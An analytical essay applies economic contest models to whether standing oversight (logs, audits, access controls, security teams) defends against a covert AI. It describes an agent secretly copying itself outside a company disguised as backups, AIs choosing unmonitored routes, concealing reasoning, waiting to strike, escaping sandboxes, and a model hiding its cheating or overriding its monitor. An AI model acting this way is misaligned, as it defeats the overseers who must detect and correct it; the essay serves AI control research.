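# Whether standing oversight means defenders never exert zero effort against covert AI

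## What contest models say about a defender who does nothing

Contest models are mathematical models of conflict that calculate two opponents' chances of winning from the effort each commits. Economists developed them to study lobbying, lawsuits and wars. Researchers who worry that people could lose control of advanced AI have adopted the idea. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes a contest in which humans and cooperative AI systems build monitoring tools while uncooperative AI systems get better at evading them.

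Contest models are hard to apply when one side does not know it has an opponent. Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, the job of maintaining its servers. The agent is a covert AI, meaning it secretly works against its overseers. Each night it copies a small part of itself to a machine outside the company and disguises the transfer as a backup. Nobody suspects the agent, but the company's software still logs every command it runs, an auditor reads a sample of the logs each month, the agent's permissions keep it out of the payroll system, and a security team is on call.

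It is unclear whether a modeller should enter zero for the company's effort. Nobody is trying to stop this agent, but the company pays every month for work that might stop it. The choice matters because, in the most common contest model, entering zero determines the result regardless of how strong the AI is.

### From effort to chances

In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya define a contest as a game in which each player exerts effort to raise the probability of winning a prize. A contest success function is the formula that converts two opponents' efforts into each one's chance of winning. It resembles the production functions economists use to describe factories, but its output is a probability that rises with a player's own effort and falls with the rival's. The two players' chances add up to one.

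Effort here means the resources a side commits to the contest, written x for the defender and y for the AI. The unit depends on the contest. Jia and colleagues mention hours of work for rivals inside an organisation and money for lobbyists, but note that money is often only what buys the effort. An army's effort is its capacity on the battlefield, which comes from soldiers, weapons and training. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) measures what attackers and defenders put in by the resources they spend, the capabilities they bring, or the wellbeing they give up. The company with the disloyal agent could have a large security budget, which is a measure of resources, and still have nobody able to competently check more than a small share of the agent's commands, which is a measure of capability.

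### The ratio form

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard contest success function in 1980. It is a ratio form, meaning that each side's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two efforts. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) still call his model the field's "workhorse benchmark" and quote his hope that it would fit any conflict between two parties.

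Defender's chance of winning = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The AI's chance is the remainder. If m equals 1, the defender's chance is its share of all the effort in the contest, so a defender who commits twice as much as the AI wins two times in three. The exponent m determines how much an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. With m at 3, the same two-to-one advantage wins eight times in nine, and with m at 0.5 it wins about 59% of the time. According to Jia and colleagues, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort has no effect as m approaches zero, and the side with more effort wins for certain as m grows without limit. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls the range above 1 "rich-rewarding" and the range below it "poor-rewarding".

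Because only the ratio of efforts matters, doubling both doesn't change either side's chance of winning. This is convenient for modellers who have no natural unit for effort, and it probably explains some of the formula's popularity.

If x is zero, the numerator is zero for every value of m, so the AI wins with certainty whether y is a thousand or a thousandth. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed to this property as an example of an implication that is not always reasonable.

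Some versions of the formula weight one side's effort more heavily than the other's. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use such a weight for an army with better technology or friendlier terrain. The weight does nothing for a defender at zero, since a multiple of zero is zero. (Jia and colleagues do list a variant that adds a constant to each side's term, and there an idle side keeps some chance.)

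The table shows how the defender's chance behaves close to zero.

| Defender's effort, as a share of the AI's | Chance if m = 0.5 | Chance if m = 1 | Chance if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 9% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 24% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Whether a little effort differs much from none therefore depends on m. A defender who commits a hundredth of what the AI commits has a 9% chance of winning when m is 0.5, but only about a one-in-a-million chance when m is 3. The argument that the company's effort is slightly above zero therefore matters when m is 0.5 but hardly at all when m is 3, unless the AI's effort is also slight.

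### The difference form

Certain defeat at zero belongs to the ratio formula and is no general law of contests. Hirshleifer's main purpose in 1989 was to set a second formula beside Tullock's. It is a difference form, in which the chances depend on the gap between the two efforts:

Defender's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(k(y - x)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and k acts like m in that a larger k makes a given gap matter more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a logistic function of this kind to model a race between two states to build superintelligent AI. The model includes a term for technological uncertainty, and as that uncertainty approaches zero, even the smallest lead becomes a sure win.

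A defender who exerts no effort still has a 1 / (1 + exp(ky)) chance of winning, where y is the opponent's effort. This chance is always above zero. With k at 0.04, it is about 27% against an opponent who commits 25 units, 1.8% against 100 units and 0.03% against 200.

Jia and colleagues review a derivation of both formulas in which each side's performance combines effort and luck, and the better performance wins. For suitable distributions of luck, the ratio form follows if luck multiplies effort, and the difference form follows if luck adds to it. Luck can't help a side that makes no effort in the ratio form, but in the difference form that side can still win by luck alone. A modeller choosing between the forms for the company and its agent is therefore partly deciding whether an accident could foil the agent when the company has made no effort to stop it.

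Hirshleifer worked through an example in which one side exerts no effort. The prize is worth 400 to the stronger side and 100 to the weaker, k is 0.04, and each unit of effort costs 1. The stronger side does best by committing about 65.8 units, and the weaker side does best by committing none, which leaves it a 6.7% chance of the prize. When k is 0.04, an extra unit of effort raises a side's chance by at most one percentage point, a maximum reached only when the two efforts are equal. That percentage point is worth 1 to the weaker side, exactly what the unit costs. When the efforts are unequal, the unit costs the weaker side more than it returns. If the weaker side matched its rival's effort, it would have an even chance, worth 50, at a cost of 65.8.

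He also explained when each form applies. The ratio form suits a clash under near-ideal conditions, where the battlefield is uniform, both sides have full information and weapons do not lose their effect. The difference form suits a conflict where there are refuges, information is imperfect and the victor gets tired or distracted.

Imperfect information describes the company's situation very well, which seems like a reason to use the difference form for covert AI, but a weak one if we accept Hirshleifer's own account of why losers keep something.

 

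On that account, the loser survives because the victor cannot find and carry off all the spoils, even when nobody resists. In the covert case, the defender, not the victor, lacks information, and this helps the AI. Hirshleifer also let his formula represent either the probability of winning everything or a share of the prize. It is easy to picture a defeated country keeping 6.7% of its wealth, but a 6.7% chance that an unopposed AI fails needs a different justification.

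The difference form also gives each side an even chance if both commit nothing, so an AI that makes no attempt at all would have a 50% chance of taking over. A modeller can remove this odd result by giving the defender a built-in advantage. But then the idle defender's chance of winning depends only on that advantage, k and the AI's effort, not on the company's logs and permissions.

### Why nobody chooses zero, and who is choosing

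Hirshleifer proved that under the ratio form neither side ever settles on zero effort. If both sides commit nothing, each has a 50% chance of winning, and either can raise its chance to 100% by committing a tiny amount. If only one side commits something, it is already certain to win, so it can always gain by committing less, as long as it still commits something. Neither situation is stable. Hirshleifer counted this result against the ratio form, because peace and surrender do happen.

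The proof that nobody chooses zero effort applies to an equilibrium, in which each side's effort is the best reply to the other's. To pick a best reply, the company would have to know that something is at stake, that a rival exists and roughly how much effort the rival is committing. The company knows none of this, so its effort against the agent is whatever its habits and past budgets supply, and the theorem doesn't rule out that this is zero.

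Unlike the defender, the AI knows about the contest, so the models' reasoning about its best reply still applies. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the best reply to a rival who exerts zero effort is any small positive effort, which secures virtually the whole prize. An AI that believes it is unopposed therefore has good reason to commit very little, and a small operation is presumably easier to hide as well. Mistakenly setting the defender's effort to zero distorts a forecast most when the AI's effort is small. If the AI commits one unit and the company's routine controls are worth one unit against it, the ratio form gives the company an even chance, whereas a model with the company's effort set to zero would give it no chance.

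Zero can be an equilibrium choice under the difference form, as in the example of the side that gives up. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) completes Hirshleifer's unfinished analysis. It shows that each contest in a broad class has exactly one equilibrium, in which the weaker side commits zero at least some of the time. In one type of equilibrium, called insurgency, the weaker side alternates unpredictably between staying inactive and attacking in force. A side that chooses zero in these models has seen the contest and judged that fighting was not worthwhile, whereas the company has made no such judgement.

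Economists have also relaxed the assumption of full information, though usually not far enough to cover the company's case. In the version Sorokin and Matros study, each player is unsure of the other's costs but knows the other is there. *Contests with a stochastic number of players* (2009) comes closer, since each potential contestant takes part only with some probability. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* gives the example of a job applicant who does not know how many others are on the shortlist. The applicant still knows there is a job to compete for. A defender who assigns some probability to a hostile AI being at work is in a similar position, unlike one who has never considered the possibility.

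### Standing oversight and mobilised response

The company's standing oversight consists of four kinds of routine work, which continue whether or not anyone suspects a threat. Monitoring records what the company's systems do and raises alerts. Audits examine a selection of those records, or the systems themselves, at intervals. Access controls limit what each system can reach. Security teams maintain all of this and investigate whatever seems wrong.

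A mobilised response is the targeted effort that defenders make once they recognise a threat. If the auditor noticed that the nightly backups were going to the wrong machine, the company might cut the agent's network connection, revoke its passwords, call in outside investigators and search every server it had touched. The size and direction of that effort would depend on what the company had learned about the agent, whereas the company fixed those of its standing oversight beforehand, mostly with other dangers in mind.

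Skaperdas and Vaidya make a similar distinction in their treatment of lobbying and litigation. They split each side's spending into long-term "capital", such as buildings and permanent staff, and "labor", such as the lawyers it hires for a particular dispute. Effort is a general function of the two, and the form of that function determines whether a defender with capital but no labour exerts any effort. If effort is the sum of the two, 9 units of capital and no labour produce an effort of 9, and standing oversight is a weaker kind of defence. If effort is the square root of their product, the same capital produces zero effort without labour and an effort of 3 with one unit of labour. Standing oversight is then only preparation for defence and doesn't stop anyone until somebody uses it.

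Access controls fit the additive case better, since a permission can block the agent without anyone watching. A log fits the other case because it is no use unless someone reads it.

### Whether effort exists, whether it reaches the AI, and what it achieves

A modeller who sets the company's effort to zero could mean that the company spends nothing, that none of its spending applies to this agent, or that the spending applies to the agent but has no effect. Different evidence bears on each claim.

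Budgets and working hours show whether the company is spending effort. In the example it clearly is, as is any organisation that pays for monitoring or employs a security team. A modeller can infer from this that resources are being spent, but not what capability they provide.

Whether a defender's effort affects a particular opponent depends on where the defender applies it. Garfinkel and Dafoe recall the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line did not cover the border with Belgium, and the German plan of attack took advantage of the gap, so much of France's heavy spending did little at the point of attack. Hausken (2007) models the same idea with a system of several components, each with its own contest between defender and attacker. If each contest follows the ratio form, any attack on a component that the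 defender ignores succeeds, however large the defender's total effort. For the company, such a component would be a blind spot, meaning a place or kind of activity that standing oversight does not examine at all. If the auditor never samples backup traffic, the monthly audit does not affect an agent that works only through that traffic. Likewise, the bar on payroll data does not hinder an agent that isn't seeking payroll data.

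It is harder to determine how much the effort lowers the AI's chance of success, and the effect need not depend on anyone intending to oppose the AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) ties an AI's success in seeking power to its own capability and to the strength of the "constraints and opposition" it meets. A locked permission is a constraint even if nobody is opposing the AI. Some models use probabilities directly instead of representing effort. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), the point at which confronting humans becomes worthwhile for an AI depends partly on the probability that humans will shut it down.

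In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, a defender's effort can hinder an attacker even when the defender has no particular attacker in mind. The attacker searches a system for undiscovered flaws to exploit and the defender searches for them to repair, and neither knows what the other has found. Any flaw that the defender finds is useless to the attacker. If there are ten flaws and the attacker finds two, both are usable when the defender does nothing. If the defender finds one of the ten, the attacker can expect to have 1.8 usable flaws, and that number falls to 1 if the defender finds five.

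The same efforts lead to very different results in the ratio form. With m at 1, a defender who raises their effort from zero to one unit against an attacker's two units goes from certain defeat to a one-in-three chance of winning. In the model of software flaws, that first unit reduces the number of flaws the attacker can expect to find by a tenth, but a covert AI may need only one of those that remain.

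## The case that defence is never zero

Some researchers expect ordinary institutions to keep AI under control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The reasons these researchers give imply that a company with routine controls is already defending itself against a covert AI, whether or not it knows the AI exists.

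They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its surroundings. They expect capability to keep growing but think people can stop a very capable system from gaining much power. They are less hopeful about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers intend, so they would put the main defences in the computer systems and institutions that an AI would have to act through. They do not write about contest models.

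Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a human should approve every action an AI takes, because the reviewer would either become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer periodic audits, real-time monitoring, limits on access, and mechanisms that stop a system when something goes wrong. A company can run all of these without suspecting its AI of anything. They also predict that controlling AI will take up a growing share of human work. If so, baseline defence b, the effort that standing oversight contributes against an AI nobody suspects, would grow as companies adopt more AI.

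TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* recommends that companies apply their usual security controls, monitoring and data protections to AI, on the grounds that most failures come from poorly defined tasks or inadequate safeguards rather than rogue systems.

Four arguments link this outlook to the claim that a defender's effort is always above zero: missing permissions stop an AI even when nobody is paying attention, defences against humans also obstruct AIs, hiding takes a lot of effort, and the risk of being caught deters AIs from acting covertly.

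### Permissions that nobody has to defend

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires. The company with the disloyal server agent followed this rule when it kept the agent out of the payroll system, and whoever set that permission may never have thought of the agent as an opponent.

A company can apply the same rule to its network. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that the AI developer Anthropic began in April 2026. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or to its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. The default block would stop the server agent's nightly copying even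 if nobody learned that the agent had tried it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which halt operations when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Suppose the company cuts off any program that sends out more than 10 gigabytes in a night. Copying 1,000 gigabytes without being cut off would then take the agent at least 100 nights instead of one.

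These controls fit a definition of effort as capability better than one of effort as spending. Withholding a permission costs almost nothing to maintain, but it can protect against a particular action better than a large team of analysts.

The argument is weakest where the company has to make exceptions. If it allows traffic to a commercial storage provider for backups, the agent may be able to open its own account there. An agent that maintains servers needs many permissions to do its job, and least privilege does not remove any of those. Blocks can also fail: as Anthropic notes, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

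### Defences against people also obstruct machines

Most security measures were a response to thieves, dishonest employees and software faults. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is futile to rely on an AI to refuse to write phishing emails, which deceive people in order to steal their passwords, because the AI often cannot tell whether it is helping a marketer or a criminal. Email filters, browser warnings, operating-system protections and staff training act on the message or its effects, regardless of who or what wrote it.

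They draw the same conclusion about an AI that acts against its developer's intent. Stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure would obstruct it, and so would the financial controls and safety regulations that already surround important decisions. A company that requires two employees to approve every large payment probably adopted the rule to prevent embezzlement, but the rule also makes it harder for a covert AI to get the money it might need to rent computers.

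Anthropic's security drive shows how much these purposes overlap. The company was worried that well-resourced attackers would target its models, and that its internal use of AI agents had outgrown traditional access control and monitoring. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Reducing the number of accounts with standing access leaves fewer for a foreign spy to steal or for one of the company's own models to misuse.

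An optimist can add that an AI seeking power has to complete several steps, such as leaving the company's network, finding computers to run on and paying for them. If there are five steps, and each has an independent control with a 20% chance of stopping the AI, the AI completes all five only about 33% of the time. This protection holds even if each control is weak and defenders don't know which AI is attempting the steps.

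That calculation assumes that the AI must pass every control. If a second route avoids all five, an AI that finds it faces no opposition from them. Hausken's model of several components raises the same difficulty for a defender whose effort is large in total but absent at the point of attack. The controls may not be independent either, since an AI skilled enough to defeat one could be able to defeat the others.

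The argument also assumes that a defence designed for human opponents still works against a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will, because they doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people using AI. Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Google, which has added language models to the software it uses to search open-source programs for flaws. Defenders can also examine the inside of an AI system, which they cannot do with a human suspect. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the limits of AI's capability, the controls would still exist, but each would obstruct the AI less.

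### The cost of staying hidden

A covert AI has to divide its resources between pursuing its aim and hiding what it is doing. The server agent must disguise its transfers as backups and stay under the nightly limit. Over 100 nights, the disguise must also pass about three monthly audits. Even if the auditor never notices anything, the agent has lost 99 nights it could have used for something else, and each night was another chance for something to go wrong.

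In a contest model, concealment reduces the AI's useful effort y and leaves the defender's effort x unchanged. Suppose an AI has 100 units and must spend half of them on hiding. In the difference form with k at 0.04, this raises an idle defender's chance of winning from 1.8% to about 12%. In the ratio form the chance remains zero, so concealment alone does not help an idle defender. If other parts of standing oversight are worth one unit of defensive effort and m is 1, concealment raises the chance in the ratio form from about 1% to about 2%.

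How much concealment hinders an AI depends on how skilled the AI is at it. Today's language models do much of their planning in a chain of thought, a written record of intermediate reasoning that a monitor can read. A model planning something hostile must either write the plan down and risk discovery or make do with less planning.

Anthropic relied heavily on this disadvantage in its August 2026 risk report, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of the report's reasoning, says the most important claim is that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", the abilities they would need to undermine oversight deliberately. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the evidence is that the models did badly in tests of reasoning opaquely, leaving things out of their chain of thought, disguising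 their actions and acting selectively.

Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now and will become less so. He also points out that the tests could miss strong covert capabilities, because a model that had them might recognise the tests and hide its ability. So even if the tests are right, they show only that concealment puts a heavy burden on current models, and a modeller shouldn't assume that this will persist.

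An AI also has no reason to conceal its activity where it knows that nobody looks. If the server agent learns that the auditor never samples backup traffic, it can stop disguising what it does there. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring had gaps an AI could in principle predict, and that there were simple ways to disable it. When the company asked several of its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they did not mention these. If the models did not know about the gaps, they would have had to hide even where it was unnecessary, whereas if they knew and kept quiet, they could have skipped concealment there.

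### Whether the risk of being caught deters

Oversight could also affect whether an AI makes an attempt at all. Let d be the AI's chance of being caught, G the value it places on success and L the loss it expects if someone catches it. If it succeeds whenever it escapes detection, and gets nothing from holding back, an attempt is worthwhile only when

(1 - d)G > dL, or equivalently d < G / (G + L)

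When the loss equals the gain, a detection chance above 50% deters the AI. When the loss is nine times the gain, anything above 10% is enough. Weak oversight can therefore deter an AI that has a lot to lose. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month, whatever it does, may have very little to lose, so the detection chance would have to be close to 100%.

An AI may also be able to wait. Mowshowitz compares it to people for whom being caught would be irreversible, who often do nothing until they are cornered, are about to lose the chance to wait, or have overwhelming evidence that they will succeed. He expects an AI that understands the risks to behave similarly, so its first attempt might come long after it became able to make one.

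On this account, oversight delays hostile action by an AI. Whether the delay helps the defender depends on which side improves faster in the meantime. A long period without incidents would be poor evidence that no AI is hostile.

There is a little experimental evidence on how models react when they expect to be checked. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by cheating on tasks. Mowshowitz reports that when testers told this model they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override its monitor. On one set of coding tasks, however, the model cheated significantly less when the testers presented the tasks as an evaluation of cheating. It often explained in its reasoning that not cheating was the desired behaviour in the evaluation.

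Neither result is clear evidence of deterrence. In the coding tasks, the model seems to have behaved well because of the prospect of a high score rather than the prospect of a penalty. The attempts at hiding fit the argument about concealment better, since the announced checks led the model to put effort into evading them.

If deterrence works, it requires some chance of detection everywhere the AI might act. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for leaving some kinds of activity entirely unmonitored and suggests giving every output, however harmless it looks, a small random chance of review. Even infrequent random checks would mean an AI couldn't be certain that a particular action would go undetected.

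### What laboratories check when nobody suspects anything

Anthropic has published the most detail about its standing oversight. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists automatic monitoring of the company's programming agent Claude Code, monitoring of proposed code changes, security monitoring, and whatever employees notice in ordinary use. In an April 2026 risk update for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company counted internal monitoring and security controls among its existing safeguards and said it hoped to extend the monitoring's coverage.

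The August report gives figures for mid-July 2026, when two AI models read records of what Anthropic's agents had done for most of its internal users. Mowshowitz's account shows that the share they read depended on the kind of activity.

| Internal activity | Share that automatic monitors read |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
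| Prompts and output from the most common coding agents, where an action might have a significant effect | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an additional sample | 0.02%, not consistently |
| Some non-coding uses | None, though the company logs most of this traffic |

A second stage filtered the alerts and passed the most worrying to researchers, who reviewed about 50 records of agents' work by hand each week. The filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but Mowshowitz notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alerts.

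These monitors read records after the fact, so they could at best lead to a response once an agent had acted. Anthropic has since added a classifier, an automatic sorting program, to its internal cybersecurity evaluations, where it was in place by the end of August. If a model tries aggressively to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, so some of the table's lower figures have probably risen.

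Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt standing rules. These include running evaluations in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, checking the seal before each one, and continuously monitoring the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. The company admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

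The figures show that Anthropic's effort is above zero, but also that its coverage depends heavily on the route an AI takes. An agent that reasons at length in the most common software is monitored every time, but none of these monitors cover the excluded non-coding uses, where only access controls, logs and other security measures remain to obstruct it.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out Anthropic's answer to the problem of partial coverage: a model that takes harmful actions will probably take several, many of them will be monitored, and the company will probably notice at least one and then probably be able to limit the damage. This argument is reasonable for a careless model that misbehaves across many tasks, but much less convincing for a covert AI that has worked out where the monitors are or needs to act only once.

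Some of this oversight is supposed to grow even if no one suspects a particular model. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires more security and deployment safeguards when models reach certain levels of capability. In contest terms, the policy ties b to the strength of the possible opponent rather than to suspicion of it. One planned measure is to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by employees or models. Mowshowitz judges that the company is not close to completing the full set of measures to which this one belongs.

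These are a company's own commitments. The United States has no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents, according to IAPS's policy analysis *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. A modeller therefore cannot use federal reports to estimate b at a given laboratory.

An assessment by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, partly tests the optimists' case. METR examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March 2026 to see whether they could start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) and keep it going despite security and monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

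The companies could redact details or withdraw from the exercise without explanation, though METR stood by its conclusions. Those conclusions give the optimists some support, because the agents could not have counted on surviving serious countermeasures. But they also suggest that routine controls at these companies might not have prevented a small operation from starting. METR attributed the agents' vulnerability to their limited abilities, which it expected to improve substantially within months.

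## The case that untargeted vigilance is weak

People who doubt that standing oversight could stop a covert AI accept that companies pay for it. They think it achieves little because defenders don't know where to aim it, while the AI can choose where, when and how to act. Their argument allows b to be above zero, as long as it is small compared with both what the AI commits and what the same defenders could do in a mobilised response.

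Two older essays contain much of this case. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described automated systems that gradually gain influence, largely by being useful, until people can no longer take it back. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (June 2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AIs with only human-level abilities could overpower humanity through numbers. He estimated that whoever trained the first such AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Christiano's argument applies if people fail to make AI systems try to do what they want, and Karnofsky's simply assumes that AIs work together against humans.

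Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and returned to the subject that July in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His 2022 essay had listed biological weapons among the means an AI might use. By 2025 he thought they were one of an AI's worst options, because an attack would put everyone on guard. He was more worried about AIs that wait, earn trust and interfere with the training of their successors. He also put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 50%, even if humanity stays reckless.

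### One place out of fifty

A company that suspects no particular AI has to divide its effort among all the places where one might act. Suppose it spreads 100 units of effort evenly across 50 places, including its backup traffic, code and payment system, and a covert AI puts 10 units into one of them. In the ratio form with m = 1, the defender's chance of winning there is 2 / (2 + 10), or about 17%. A modeller who enters the company's whole budget instead of the 2 units spent there gets 100 / (100 + 10), or about 91%.

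Dividing a budget among 50 places has the same effect as multiplying the AI's effort by 50. To have an even chance, the company would need 10 units in every place, or 500 in total, which is five times its budget. To reach 91%, it would need 5,000 in total. The result also depends on m. With its original budget, the company's chance in the place the AI chooses is 31% if m is 0.5 and 0.8% if m is 3.

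Concentrating effort on the most likely places doesn't help against an AI that can see where the effort goes. If the company puts 8 units into each of ten places and half a unit into each of the other forty, its chance of catching the AI rises to 44% in the ten and falls to 5% in the forty, so the AI picks one of the forty.

Fifty may also be too low. An introductory article by AISafety.info argues that a superintelligent AI would have a huge range of strategies, such as making money in markets, persuading people, breaking into devices and inventing weapons. It compares guessing the AI's plan to guessing a chess grandmaster's next move, which only an equally good player could do reliably. The article's list ends with strategies nobody has thought of, and no defender can plan for those. The AIs Karnofsky describes are less capable, but many of their routes run outside the company that built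 them. They might recruit people to rent servers and buy property. Because humans would officially own the property, the authorities could find it very hard to discover what was happening there.

Optimists can fairly object that the arithmetic assumes each unit of effort works in only one place. Anthropic's default block on outbound traffic, for example, covers every machine in the cluster. If a tenth of the company's budget goes to controls that work equally well everywhere, each place gets 10 units from those controls and 1.8 from the rest of the budget, and the defender's chance rises from 17% to 54%. If the company instead learned where the AI was and moved a tenth of its budget there, its chance in that place would be no better.

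The AI's effort can also be diluted if it has to act in several places. Suppose it must get through five places and divides its 10 units among them. It then has 2 units against the defender's 2 in each place, and about a 3% chance of winning all five. If it can bring all 10 units to each place in turn, its chance is 40%. Spreading effort thinly is therefore a serious problem for the defender if the AI needs only one success and few controls work everywhere. A modeller can't tell from the size of a security budget whether either condition holds.

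### Warnings that look like faults

Even when oversight detects something, somebody has to interpret it. An auditor who finds the server agent's backups going to the wrong machine will probably conclude that someone set them up badly. An engineer then corrects the address and closes the ticket, and the agent learns that people check where its backups go.

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Wohlstetter examined why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised a government that could read top-secret Japanese codes. In a later paper, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), she defined a signal as evidence that points to an adversary's action or intention, and noise as the irrelevant or inconsistent signs around it. American agencies held many signals of the attack, but each had only some of them, mixed with far more noise. The signals look obvious in hindsight because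 people forget the noise first.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor that the US government had been highly alert and "just expected wrong". He listed ordinary ways organisations fail to act, such as an alarm that has gone off so often that someone disconnects it, a watchman who is afraid to wake a superior, and a danger everyone assumes someone else is handling. He also thought planners tend to mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable. An AI that works against its own company is still unfamiliar to most auditors.

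The political scientist Richard Betts was more interested in what leaders do with a warning. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that they often dismiss correct estimates, and that no reorganisation can cure this. David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff, lost credibility when an attack he had thought likely in May 1973 did not come. He was right in October, but he could no longer persuade his colleagues. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), Betts found the same disbelief in other wars. Stalin had ample warning of the German invasion of 1941, but thought he could prevent it by avoiding defensive measures that might provoke Germany.

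Disbelief is often reasonable, because attacks are rare. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was wrong only twice. The company's auditor is in a similar position. Let q be the defender's suspicion, the probability it assigns to a hostile AI being at work. Suppose q is one in a thousand, and a misdirected backup is 25 times as likely with a hostile AI as without one. After finding one, the auditor should raise q to only about 2.4%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to about 38%, which might well justify a mobilised response. But if one faulty settings file could explain both clues, the second adds very little. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats an intelligence analyst's decision to raise the alarm in these terms, but also lets the analyst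 wait to learn more.

People already seem to misread AI systems in this way. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), the think tank's Mariami Tkeshelashvili says people often dismiss troubling behaviour in working AI systems as "glitches". Karnofsky fears that even a disaster could go unrecognised. Many customers use AI models under agreements that delete every record of the interaction, so investigators might blame the person whose account the AI had used. He says keeping the records would be technically easy, but privacy and commercial demands are obstacles.

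Routine controls could delay a mobilised response. Christiano thought people might be unable to agree on expensive precautions until they saw a clear warning, and that if they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. In that case a higher b would keep q low. Betts cites a related paradox in which an attacker cancels because the defender has prepared, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm. An AI that stopped its transfers as soon as someone asked about them would damage the auditor's credibility in the same way.

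On the other hand, standing oversight can work without a correct diagnosis. The engineer who corrects the backup address stops the copying even if they are wrong about its cause. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in 2026, the company reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). It didn't need to suspect an AI, because an intrusion is alarming whoever commits it. The misdirected backup is a harder case, because the agent has permission to make backups and remains in place after the address is corrected.

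The history of surprise attacks may also make warnings look less useful than they are, because attacks that a warning prevented leave little evidence. However, the governments in these cases at least knew who their enemies were.

Defenders can reduce misreading by deciding in advance what counts as a warning. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt a method from intelligence agencies. They list seven indicators, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and define warning levels from 0 to 5. Isolated incidents in working systems correspond to level 2, while a single case that combines three or more indicators is one sign of level 4. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applies the list to an incident in which Anthropic's model Claude treated real computer systems as part of a security exercise, and classes it as unauthorised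 resource acquisition. Such a list makes it harder to dismiss each oddity separately, at least while people keep using it, but Betts warned that reforms meant to prevent intelligence failures tend to atrophy.

### Learning where the checks are

An employee who wants to steal from a company can learn its routines, and so can an AI that works there. Christiano pointed out that if overseers give more influence to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. He expected an influence-seeking AI to game whatever standard they applied. Current models already have part of the ability this requires. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that researchers have observed models changing their behaviour when they detect an evaluation.

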